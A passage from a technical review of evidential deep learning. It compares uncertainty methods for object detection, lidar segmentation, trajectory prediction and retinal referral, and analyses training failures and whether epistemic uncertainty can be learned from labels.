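EvCenterNet outputs two evidence values for each class at each point of the image, one for and one against the point being the centre of an object of that class. It also predicts the object's width and height by deep evidential regression. Nallapareddy and colleagues use the uncertainties to focus training on the least certain points and to draw an inner and an outer box around each object.

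The detector was trained on KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and also tested on images from other collections. The table gives average precision in percent. Missed objects and false alarms both lower this score. The calibration error is in percentage points.

| | Images per second | Cars, KITTI | Cyclists, KITTI | Cars, nuImages | Pedestrians, nuImages | Calibration error, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
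| Plain detector | 20.6 | 87.3 | 54.4 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Dropout, five passes | 4.2 | 87.6 | 49.5 | 42.8 | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of five | 4.1 | 89.5 | 56.9 | 38.6 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| EvCenterNet | 18.7 | 88.0 | 63.4 | 46.5 | 26.3 | 4.5 |

The ensemble was better calibrated and slightly better at finding cars in familiar scenes, while EvCenterNet was more accurate on the unfamiliar images. But the evidential outputs may not explain EvCenterNet's advantage, because unlike the ensemble, it also had added layers, extra weight on the rare points that are object centres, and other changes to the loss. Removing the extra weight from an otherwise similar version of EvCenterNet lowered its precision on KITTI cars from 87.3% to 76.4%. CertainNet, a single-pass detector that is not evidential, reached 44.3% on nuImages cars, close to EvCenterNet's 46.5%.

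Another weakness is that EvCenterNet reports only the epistemic part of its uncertainty about box size, and labels cannot determine how deep evidential regression divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, avoid that problem by treating the position of a box as a classification. YOLOv8, the detector they modified, already describes the distance to each edge of a box as a distribution over 16 bins. They replaced its softmax with evidence for each bin, so every edge has its own vacuity, 16/S.

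After training on KITTI, this detector had a mean average precision of 86.3% on new KITTI images, compared with 91.0% for the original. On MUSES, which contains scenes in bad weather, the figures were 6.7% and 6.1%, and on nuScenes they were 17.3% and 17.8%. The benefit was in ranking wrong boxes above correct ones by uncertainty, measured by AUROC:

| Uncertainty score | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
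|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, entropy | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Evidential detector, entropy | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Evidential detector, vacuity | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Evidential training clearly improved the ranking, but vacuity did slightly worse than the entropy of the same network's probabilities. The gap between vacuity and entropy was larger on the two unfamiliar datasets, where a measure of missing evidence ought to be most useful. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues did not compare the method with dropout or an ensemble, and did not report running times.

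A score attached to a box also gives no information about objects the detector missed. With a precision of 6.7%, missed objects may well be a larger danger than badly placed boxes.

### Labelling lidar measurements

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. A segmentation network labels each measured point as road, car, person and so on. Researchers score the network by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of points correctly given a label divided by the number that either the network or the human annotators gave that label.

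Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) tested several older evidential losses on this task in *Invascal*. With one network on the SemanticKITTI dataset, the squared-error loss and penalty of the 2018 method reduced the IoU for people from 63.7% to 3.7%, and for bicycles from 32.2% to zero. Yet this version had the lowest calibration error of the five they compared, at 2.5 percentage points against 6.0 for ordinary training. People and bicycles account for few lidar points, so a network can be well calibrated on average while hardly recognising them. With another network and dataset, however, the same loss gave an IoU for people of 70.5%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training.

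Their own method separates the choice of class from the amount of evidence, as natural posterior networks do, but without a density model. One part of the network outputs softmax probabilities πₖ, and another outputs the total evidence s directly. The Dirichlet parameters are again

αₖ = 1 + s × πₖ,

so the vacuity is K/(K + s). With three classes and softmax probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, total evidence of 3 gives a vacuity of 0.5 and projected probabilities of 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. Raising s to 27 lowers the vacuity to 0.1 and gives 0.75, 0.12 and 0.12. The preferred class stays the same.

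During training, the target for 1 − u is the softmax probability of the correct class, capped at 0.99, so the vacuity u becomes a prediction of how badly the classifier will do. Suppose a point is equally likely to be road or pavement, and the softmax correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The target is then 0.5 whichever label is correct, so the vacuity settles at 0.5 even if the training set contains millions of such points. Such a prediction can be useful in a car, but it does not measure how much the network has learned about similar points.

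Across six combinations of network and dataset, the method's mean IoU was 53.5%, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training and 49.0% for the 2018-style loss. Turacan and colleagues compared its speed and calibration with those of other methods, including temperature scaling, on scans from rainy rural roads in Australia. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant fitted on held-out data before applying softmax.

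| | Scans per second | Calibration error, all classes | Calibration error, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 4.8 | 62.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.3 | 3.7 | 57.5 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 3.6 | 3.9 | 54.5 |
| Invascal | 64.9 | 2.8 | 54.2 |

Dropout looks especially slow here because it was run with 50 passes, while the EvCenterNet paper used only five. Invascal had the best overall calibration, but every method's confidence was off by more than 50 percentage points for people. The comparison includes no ensemble.

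Another segmentation task combines the images from a car's cameras into a map seen from above. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared softmax entropy, an energy score, dropout, an ensemble and evidential networks on three datasets. They suggest that a car could use the uncertainty to decide when to return control to the driver. They also argue that the averaged cross-entropy loss makes evidential networks overconfident, because adding evidence for the correct class keeps lowering the loss even after the prediction is right. With a modified loss, their evidential network improved the detection of unfamiliar objects by an average of 4.8% over the next-best method.

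### Predicting where others will go

A car also has to predict how other road users will move. The network in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) predicts several possible paths for each road user. It produces the four outputs of deep evidential regression for each coordinate of each future position, and a Dirichlet distribution over the choice between paths.

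Marvi and colleagues add the epistemic and aleatoric variances to get the uncertainty of a position. The trade-off between ν and β leaves this sum unchanged, so their score is less vulnerable to it than EvCenterNet's. They then average these sums over positions and paths and multiply the result by the Dirichlet's vacuity.

One prediction took 5.6 milliseconds, compared with about 50 milliseconds for dropout or an ensemble. The test data contain ten measurements a second, so even an ensemble might keep up if one prediction covers every road user in the scene. But a car's computer also has other work to do in that tenth of a second.

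On the Argoverse 2 dataset, the evidential network's closest predicted path was on average 0.83 metres from the true one, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble and 1.06 for both dropout and the original network. On Argoverse 1, the evidential network and the ensemble were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.61. The researchers grouped the ensemble's 30 paths and averaged each group so that they could compare equal numbers of paths, and their way of grouping and averaging may account for part of the difference. The evidential network was also trained with a different loss from the networks in the ensemble, which could explain its better accuracy without any contribution from the uncertainty.

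To test the uncertainty estimates, they measured how quickly the average error falls as the least certain predictions are removed, using the area under the curve. The areas on Argoverse 2 were 0.32 for the evidential network, 0.34 for the ensemble and 0.37 for the original network. But a more accurate network's curve starts lower, which also reduces the area. The areas divided by each network's average error are 0.39, 0.37 and 0.35 respectively, and a random order would give about 0.5. This suggests that the evidential score ranked errors no better than the original network's uncertainty did.

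Marvi and colleagues also used the score to choose training data. They trained a network on half of Argoverse 2, then added another quarter of the dataset. Adding the most uncertain examples reduced the error to 0.81 metres, compared with 0.85 for a random choice. Training on the full dataset gave a slightly higher error of 0.83 metres than choosing the most uncertain examples, but the smaller runs continued from an already trained network, so the extra training may explain that difference.

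*Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compares its proposed method, an ensemble of three, with an evidential network. The task was to tell whether a simulated radar signal came from one vehicle or two, and to estimate their directions. The ensemble's estimate was within 5 degrees for 87% of single vehicles and 80% of pairs, compared with 68% and 74% for the evidential network. The comparison could favour the ensemble, since developers usually choose the rivals for their own method.

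On distorted signals, the evidential network scored slightly better than the ensemble on risk at different rates of abstention (33.5 against 37.3, where lower is better). However, Kulkarni and Reddy's measure of risk adds the predicted variance to the squared error, so it penalises high predicted uncertainty even when the distortion justifies it. The ensemble's predicted standard deviation reached 80 degrees on the most distorted signals. The evidential network may have scored better only because it predicted less uncertainty.

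### Referring retinal photographs to a doctor

Photographs of the retina can reveal diseases that cause blindness, but there are too few specialists to examine them all. A network can handle the clear cases and refer the rest to an ophthalmologist. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) had already shown with dropout sampling that referring uncertain cases could improve the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy.

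Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, applied evidential learning to eight retinal conditions and a normal category. They collected 10,034 photographs from five eye clinics and used 6,016 for training. The network refers an image if the vacuity for that image is at least 0.1158, a threshold they chose on separate validation images. With nine categories, this means the network needs about 69 units of evidence to make a diagnosis on its own.

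The researchers tested the network on held-out images from the same collection, a public set from a different source, and a set of early or ambiguous cases. The F1 scores below, in percent, combine the share of diagnoses that were correct with the share of cases found, averaged over the nine categories. Scores after referral cover only the images the network did not refer.

| Test images | Number | Ordinary network, F1 | Evidential network, F1 | F1 after referral | Referred | Referred although correct |
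|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 2,010 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Different source | 435 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 23.2% | 15.4% |
| Early or ambiguous | 3,716 | 64.7 | 77.2 | 91.9 | 47.6% | 30.1% |

On the images from a different source, referral raised the F1 score by almost ten points, but the network had diagnosed two-thirds of the referred images correctly. A doctor would review 23 images in every 100 to catch about eight errors. For the early or ambiguous cases, the doctor would review almost half of the images.

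The network also referred 87% of 1,380 photographs showing retinal diseases outside its nine categories. It would have given the other 184 or so a confident but wrong diagnosis. It failed to flag about 650 of 17,125 ordinary photographs of objects and scenes.

Wang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves. They report higher F1 scores for the evidential network than for dropout, an ensemble or the entropy of an ordinary network, although after referral the difference from the ensemble was not statistically significant on the held-out images. Their ensemble was also weak because, to save time, they took its members from different stages of a single training run, which probably made them more alike than separately trained networks. The evidential network was best at detecting unfamiliar images on most datasets, but ordinary entropy was slightly better on one and the ensemble on another.

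Running time matters much less here than in a car. The evidential network took 0.34 milliseconds per photograph, so five networks of the same speed would need less than 2 milliseconds, a difference no patient would notice. A single pass is more useful for large three-dimensional scans, or on a portable camera with a small processor.

### From a ranking to a probability of error

A useful ranking is enough to decide which cases a doctor should review first. If a specialist can check only 20 of a clinic's 100 photographs each day, the clinic can send the 20 with the highest vacuity. The actual values don't matter for this purpose. Multiplying all of a network's evidence by ten would lower Wang and colleagues' threshold from 0.116 to 0.013, but the same images would be above it.

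A vacuity of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of error, or any other fixed chance. The threshold of 0.1158 stayed the same in all three tests, but the F1 score for images below it fell from 99.6% to 91.9%. For age-related macular degeneration among the early or ambiguous cases, it was only 76.6%. To find the error rate below a threshold, a clinic would have to check the network against confirmed diagnoses of its own patients, and repeat the check if it changed its camera or began screening a different population. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* cites several studies in which the performance of retinal AI varied with such changes.

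Conformal prediction is a general method for turning a score into a stated error rate. It uses labelled cases to decide how many answers to include in each prediction, so that the correct one is among them, say, 95% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over cases, and the basic version requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. Online versions can adapt when conditions change, but they must be given the correct answers during operation. *ELLIPSE* rejects them because people would have to annotate the correct path for the robot.

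### Evidence from real use

The driving studies above used recorded data or simulated radar signals. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) uses evidential uncertainty to control a vehicle, but its developers tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. Several of Marvi's co-authors work at Mercedes-Benz, but their paper reports only experiments on public datasets and does not mention use in the company's cars. As described, all these systems are research prototypes.

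Wang and colleagues considered their retinal network ready for clinical use, but they had tested it only on stored images. Their scores after referral exclude the referred cases, so the scores do not measure how accurate the network and a doctor would be together. A busy doctor might overlook an error in a flagged image, or start to ignore the flags if most are unnecessary. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), which applies dropout sampling to synthetic brain scans, calls for prospective studies of whether uncertainty flags change how neuroradiologists review scans and help them catch errors in the time they have.

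## Training failures: activations, zero evidence and the strength of the regularizer, 2022 to 2026

One lidar network trained with the 2018 method's loss could barely recognise people. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) describes a comparable failure on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A network using the 2018 method's ReLU activation and squared-error loss reached 36% accuracy, almost 40 percentage points below the same network with softmax. Pandey and Yu attribute this to the activation, which turns the network's scores into evidence.

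### Examples that teach nothing

To learn from an example, a network calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each score moved slightly, and adjusts its weights accordingly. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the scores are −3, −1 and −2. ReLU turns every negative score into zero, so the evidence is (0, 0, 0) and the squared-error loss is 0.833. Raising the first score to −2.9 changes neither the evidence nor the loss. All the gradients are zero, so the network learns nothing from this example even though it has the label. With softmax and cross-entropy, the first class would get a probability of 0.09, and the gradient on its score would be 0.09 − 1 = −0.91, so training would push that score up sharply.

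Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), and the exponential, exp(z), give positive evidence for every score, but their gradients can still be small. The 2018 paper's logarithmic loss is log S − log α_c, where c is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is (1/S − 1/α_c) times the slope of the activation. In the last column below, the second score is 10 instead of −1, so the network strongly favours a wrong class.

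| Activation | Evidence at a score of −3 | Gradient on the correct score | Gradient on a wrong score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Softplus | 0.049 | −0.032 | 0.08 |
| Exponential | 0.050 | −0.033 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, for comparison | none | −0.91 | 1.00 |

Pandey and Yu proved that the gradients vanish at zero evidence for all three activations and all three losses in the 2018 paper. The penalty on misleading evidence doesn't help, because it leaves out the correct class. They also proved that the exponential has the steepest slope when the score z is negative. Its slope there is 1 + exp(z) times that of softplus, which is never more than twice as steep. The difference is much larger when there is strong evidence for a wrong class, which the exponential corrects about as strongly as softmax does.

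With softplus or the exponential, evidence approaches zero but never reaches it, so learning slows but doesn't stop. Even with ReLU, other examples can change the shared weights enough to raise a score back above zero. That didn't happen in a small test with four handwritten digits, where the ReLU network produced no evidence for two of them and was still only 50% accurate after 100 training steps, while a softmax network learned all four.

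Pandey and Yu's correction adds the term −u × log e_c to the loss, where e_c is the evidence for the correct class and the vacuity u is held constant. With the exponential activation, log e_c is the correct class's score, so the term adds −u to the gradient of the loss with respect to that score. In the example with scores of −3, −1 and −2, u is 0.84, which brings the total gradient to −0.88, close to that of softmax. As evidence accumulates, both u and the correction shrink.

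### Too strong a penalty

A strong penalty pushes examples towards zero evidence, where the gradients are weakest. Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the logarithmic loss and different values of λ, the weight on the penalty. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 1%, and an ordinary softmax network scored 75.7%.

| λ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with correction |
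|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.01 | 54.2 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62.3 |

At λ = 1, the full weight in the 2018 method, the exponential did much worse than softplus, contrary to what Pandey and Yu's theory suggests. They also found that, of 50,000 training images, 48,318 averaged at most 0.01 units of evidence per class with the exponential, compared with 29,483 with softplus and 30 with the correction. A likely reason is that the exponential also strengthens the penalty's gradient. Their analysis shows that this gradient fades for very large wrong evidence with ReLU and softplus, but not with the exponential.

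Accuracy is even more sensitive to the penalty with the squared-error loss. With the exponential activation, it fell from 75.7% without a penalty to 43.0% at λ = 0.001 and 1% at λ = 0.01. Pandey and Yu point out that this loss can never exceed 2, so the penalty easily outweighs it. The loss also changes little as evidence is added when there are many classes. With 100 classes, starting from no evidence, it falls by only 0.02 per unit of evidence added for the correct class, compared with 0.99 for the logarithmic loss.

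A strong penalty does less harm if its weight is raised gradually. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues got 88.5% accuracy from the 2018 method when the weight rose to 1 over ten epochs, but 75.0% when it was 1 from the start.

The penalty also ties the amount of evidence to how often the classifier is wrong. Davies and colleagues found a correlation of almost −1 on digits, but it was weaker, at −0.49 and −0.40, for two methods that also learn from unfamiliar inputs. On a collection of messages covering 20 topics, a simple classifier given only the total strength named the right topic 76% of the time, compared with 80% for the full model.

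### Too weak a penalty

Without a penalty, evidence has no upper limit. If there are three classes and all the evidence e supports the correct one, the logarithmic loss is log((3 + e)/(1 + e)). This is 0.167 for 10 units of evidence, 0.020 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. More evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss, however few examples the network has seen, so the final amount of evidence depends partly on when training stops.

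In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) altered CIFAR-100 images with the fast gradient sign method to cause mistakes. Without a penalty, vacuity stayed low as the attacks grew stronger and accuracy fell. A larger penalty weight λ raised vacuity on the altered images but made the network less accurate. They also tested a network that restores blurred faces and had to choose among 1,024 stored image codes. Without a penalty, its vacuity stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.005, and low vacuity did not indicate that a choice was correct. With λ = 0.01, choices with lower vacuity were more accurate.

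These results can be consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, whose networks detected OOD images better without the penalty. A network can assign far too much evidence to unfamiliar images and still detect them well, as long as it assigns even more to familiar ones. The penalty mainly helps when vacuity on unfamiliar images needs to be high in absolute terms, and how high it gets depends on λ.

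### A wider test of the correction

Pandey and colleagues extended the 2023 correction to any activation by applying it to the correct class's score whenever that score is negative. They also proposed an activation that equals exp(z) for negative scores and z + 1 for positive ones, which keeps the exponential's slope near zero evidence without letting large scores produce enormous amounts of evidence. This activation performed about as well as softplus and the exponential. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

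| Task | Softplus | With correction | Exponential | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, five examples per class | 47.9 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, one example per class | 38.9 | 46.6 | 37.5 | 46.5 |

With plenty of data, the correction adds less than one point. The large gains are in the last two rows, where examples are scarce and λ is 1. A weaker penalty might have avoided some of those losses, but the correction makes the choice of λ matter much less.

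The results on activations have held up less well. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pandey and Yu's exponential network scored 89.9% in 2023, against 85.2% for softplus, but in the 2025 results the two are almost equal. Chen and colleagues used the squared error of the projected probabilities on CIFAR-10 and found softplus slightly more accurate than the exponential and clearly better at OOD detection, scoring 85.5 against 82.4. Pandey and Yu had found the reverse when they separated CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the exponential, 0.81 for softplus and 0.87 for plain softmax. ReLU did worst in nearly all of these comparisons, but which of the other two does better seems to depend on the loss, the penalty and the data.

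The correction also does not make the probabilities reliable. At λ = 1 on CIFAR-100, the uncorrected network had a calibration error of only 1.6 percentage points, because it was 34% accurate and gave nearly uniform predictions. The corrected network was about 70% accurate but badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 26 points. In the test with five examples per class, the correction raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 0.63 to 0.88. But Pandey and colleagues ranked the images by one minus the highest probability, so this improvement is not evidence about vacuity.

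### Changing the loss and the prior weight

Fisher-information EDL, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023, weights the loss by how informative the evidence is. Fisher information measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in one of its parameters. For class k of a Dirichlet it is ψ₁(αₖ) − ψ₁(S), where ψ₁ is the derivative of the digamma function. With parameters (9, 2, 1), this gives 0.03, 0.56 and 1.56, so the loss gives more weight to classes with little evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Fisher-information EDL did no better than the 2018 method on CIFAR-10, with an OOD detection score of 82.0 against 82.3. It helped more when data were scarce, raising accuracy from 69% to 79% with ten classes and 20 examples of each.

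Chen and colleagues' R-EDL changes two other choices. It tunes the prior weight W instead of fixing it at K, so that αₖ = eₖ + W/K and u = W/S. It also drops the variance term from the squared-error loss, because that term keeps pushing the network to make the Dirichlet narrower. Re-EDL, the later version, drops the penalty too. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the researchers removed each part. Detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, averaged over six OOD sets.

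| Parts kept from the 2018 method | Accuracy | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| W = K, variance term, penalty | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| Variance term, penalty | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| W = K, penalty | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| W = K, variance term | 90.2 | 84.5 |
| Penalty (R-EDL) | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Variance term | 90.3 | 84.5 |
| W = K | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| None (Re-EDL) | 90.1 | 85.5 |

Removing the penalty improved detection in every pairing, by 0.7 to 2.8 points. The variance term changed the result by at most one point. Tuning W added about 1.4 points with the penalty in place but almost nothing without it. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.8 to 1.8 points, so only the penalty's effect stands out.

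One reason to expect W to matter little is that an opinion depends only on the ratio of evidence to W, and a network can learn to output more evidence. With 100 classes and W = 100, the case Chen and colleagues had objected to, a network can reach a probability of 0.99 by outputting 10,000 units of evidence for one class.

Dropping the variance term doesn't stop evidence from growing either. With three classes and all the evidence, e, on the correct one, the remaining error is 6/(3 + e)², which again approaches zero only as e grows without limit. Without the penalty, Re-EDL gave the correct class an average of 830 units of evidence, compared with 1,123 when Chen and colleagues kept W = K and the variance term.

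### What the ablations imply about subjective logic

Subjective logic doesn't require W = K, the variance term or the penalty, so removing them does not test it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the essential part is the projected probability, which includes a share of the uncertainty mass. They test this more directly in another experiment by setting W to zero, so that the network divides each softplus output by the sum of all the outputs. Every opinion is then dogmatic, meaning that it has no uncertainty mass.

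This network's detection score was 83.5, compared with 81.3 for plain softmax and 82.3 for the complete 2018 method. Restoring a tuned W raised it to 85.5. About half of Re-EDL's gain over softmax therefore came from replacing the exponential with softplus, and the other half from adding a constant to each output before dividing. Neither change needs subjective logic to justify it. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the even split is only a rough estimate.

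Chen and colleagues' results also allow a check on vacuity. For the 2018 method, ranking images by vacuity and ranking them by highest probability both gave an average detection score of 82.3. The penalty explains why. If it removes all the evidence for wrong classes and leaves e units for one class, the highest probability is (e + 1)/(e + K) and the vacuity is K/(e + K), so

highest probability = 1 − u × (K − 1)/K.

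The two measures then rank images in the same order, and the network's opinion contains only one number besides its chosen class. Without the penalty, which was meant to make vacuity trustworthy, Re-EDL scored 85.5 by vacuity and 84.4 by highest probability. On these data, vacuity was a slightly better guide than an ordinary probability only after the researchers removed the penalty.

The penalty still has some value as an ordinary regularizer. When Chen and colleagues added moderate noise to the test images, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, was 45.7% accurate and Re-EDL 44.2%. R-EDL also distinguished noisy images from clean ones better.

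### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, kept a second-order distribution but replaced the Dirichlet, which cannot represent hesitation between distinct possibilities. Besides α, their network outputs a probability pₖ for each class and a single number τ. These outputs define a mixture of K Dirichlets. The k-th Dirichlet has weight pₖ, and its parameters are α with τ added to the entry for class k. If τ = 1 and each pₖ is proportional to αₖ, the mixture is an ordinary Dirichlet.

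This distribution can describe the bag in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. With α = (20, 20), τ = 60 and equal weights, it mixes Beta(80, 20) and Beta(20, 80), which have narrow peaks at 0.8 and 0.2. The variance of the chance of heads is 0.092, and almost all of it comes from the gap between the peaks.

Yoon and Kim also dropped the KL penalty. In its place they added the squared error of the probabilities pₖ, and they limited how sharply the outputs can change with the input. They trained on ordinary digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD set. The 2018 method's epistemic uncertainty overlapped heavily for ambiguous digits and clothing, while theirs separated the two. The penalty makes ambiguous images look as if they lack evidence, so dropping it should help by itself, and the flexible distribution may not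 account for all of the improvement.

A network that can represent two peaks may still be unable to learn them from labels. Suppose someone draws a new coin from the bag for every toss. Half the tosses land heads, as they would with fair coins. Like the 2018 loss, Yoon and Kim's main loss includes the variance of the predicted distribution. For these tosses, the main loss averages 0.68 with the two correct peaks but only 0.50 with Beta(50, 50), which has a single peak at 0.5, even though no coin in the bag is fair. Their extra term is the same in both cases, so training would favour the wrong distribution.

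## Whether a network can learn epistemic uncertainty from labels, 2022 to 2024

Training on tosses from the bag of coins would favour the wrong second-order distribution, and the problem is not limited to that bag. In 2022 Bengs and colleagues traced it to a difference between labels and beliefs. A label is a sample from the true probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from enough labels. To learn a second-order distribution in the same way, it would need samples from that distribution, each of them a whole vector of probabilities. No such samples can exist for a single coin, because the coin has one fixed chance of heads. The spread of a Beta distribution over that chance describes what someone knows about the coin, and tosses are not samples of that knowledge.

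Estimating probabilities is even harder for a photograph than for a coin. A coin can be tossed many times, but a training set usually has only one label per photograph, so a network's estimate of the label probabilities has to rely on the assumption that similar photographs have similar probabilities.

### Proper scoring rules

For first-order probabilities, the right loss makes labels sufficient. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, a forecaster announces q, and L(q, y) is the loss when the result is y. The expected loss is

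S(q, p) = p × L(q, heads) + (1 − p) × L(q, tails).

The loss is a proper scoring rule if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if every forecast other than p does worse.

The Brier score in its simplest form is (y − q)², where q is the forecast probability of heads and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the true probability of heads is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². When p is 0.7, that is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.7 and 0.22 for a forecast of 0.8. The absolute gap |y − q| is not a proper score. Its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a forecaster can lower the expected score by exaggerating.

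The absolute gap is also the error rate of someone who guesses heads at random with probability q. Always guessing the likelier side does better than guessing in proportion to the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues point out that something very similar happens when a network predicts a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability.

### A coin without a penalty

Most evidential losses for classification take a first-order loss and average it over the predicted second-order distribution. If that distribution has mean m and variance v, and a share f of the tosses landed heads, the average Brier score is

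f(1 − f) + (m − f)² + v.

The variance only adds to the loss. After seven heads in ten tosses, Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives Beta(8, 4), which has a loss of 0.228. A spike at 0.7, which puts all the probability on that value, has a loss of 0.210. The spike also has the lower loss after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest for complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

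The same happens with cross-entropy and any other convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss of the predictions, so replacing a distribution with a spike at its mean cannot raise the loss. A Beta distribution can get ever closer to a spike but never become one, so without a penalty its total strength grows without limit.

### A coin with a penalty

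The usual remedy is to add λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. Bayes' rule also balances the data against a prior, but it counts the prior once for the whole dataset, whereas evidential losses apply the penalty to every training example. More tosses then add to both sides of the balance equally. With cross-entropy, the best distribution is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ),

in which the number of tosses does not appear. Shen and colleagues later proved a general version for networks. The standard deviations for the coin are:

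| Tosses | Heads | Bayes' rule | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

Each positive λ matches Bayes' rule at only one sample size, 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, the predicted uncertainty is smaller after one toss than after a thousand, although it should be larger.

Lowering λ as data accumulate would fix this for one coin. Bengs and colleagues mention the idea, but note that someone would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. It still would not be enough for a network, because the loss has only one λ. If the inputs are the names of two coins, one tossed ten times and the other 1,000 times, the first needs λ = 0.1 and the second needs λ = 0.001.

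### Three theorems and a mistaken proof

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for an acceptable loss. As the sample grows, the expected uncertainty of the loss-minimising distribution must never rise, and must fall at some point. In the limit, the distribution must shrink to a spike at the true probability. They then stated three theorems:

- Without a penalty, a convex loss gives a spike at every sample size, which violates the first requirement.
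- If λ is too large, the distribution never shrinks to a spike, which violates the second.
- If λ is positive but too small, the result is again a spike at every sample size.

They allowed that some values of λ might lie between the last two ranges, though they expected tighter bounds to narrow the gap.

Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the second and third theorems wrongly set the differential entropy of a spike to zero, when it is minus infinity. The penalty is the negative of that entropy, up to a constant. For a bell curve, the divergence from flat is about 5.5 at a standard deviation of 0.001 and 12.4 at a millionth, and it grows without limit as the curve narrows. A true spike therefore has an infinite penalty at any positive λ and can never be the optimum, so the third theorem is false.

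The correction strengthens the second theorem's conclusion. For every positive λ, some epistemic uncertainty remains however many examples there are. The overall conclusion still holds because the first theorem never depended on the faulty step. One limit is that the analysis uses a penalty on the whole distribution, as posterior networks do, while the 2018 method leaves the correct class out of its penalty.

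The simulations in the 2022 paper are less convincing than the algebra. Bengs and colleagues tossed simulated coins, used the Brier score as the loss, and searched for the best mixture of two Beta distributions. To measure its spread, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy in bits, which is 0 if all the probability is in one bin and 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin, the averages over ten runs were:

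| λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

They read the bottom rows as confirming the theory, because the distribution is still far from a spike after 100,000 tosses. But the entropy falls steadily in the last three rows, and it depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, it is 8.19 both for 100 tosses at λ = 1 and for 1,000 at λ = 10. We would expect this pattern if the program counted the penalty once per dataset, rather than on every toss as in the paper's formula. With the penalty on every toss, the entropy would level off as the observed frequency settled. With a once-per-dataset penalty, the spread does go to zero, so the table shows how much λ matters but doesn't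 illustrate the failure in the second theorem.

The table for a coin with a 5% chance of heads supports a different criticism, that the uncertainty depends on which loss the researcher picks. At λ = 1 and 100,000 tosses, the entropy of the distribution for this coin was 3.21, almost the same as for the fair coin. Bayes' rule would make the distribution for the 5% coin less than half as wide as the fair coin's.

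### Could some other loss work?

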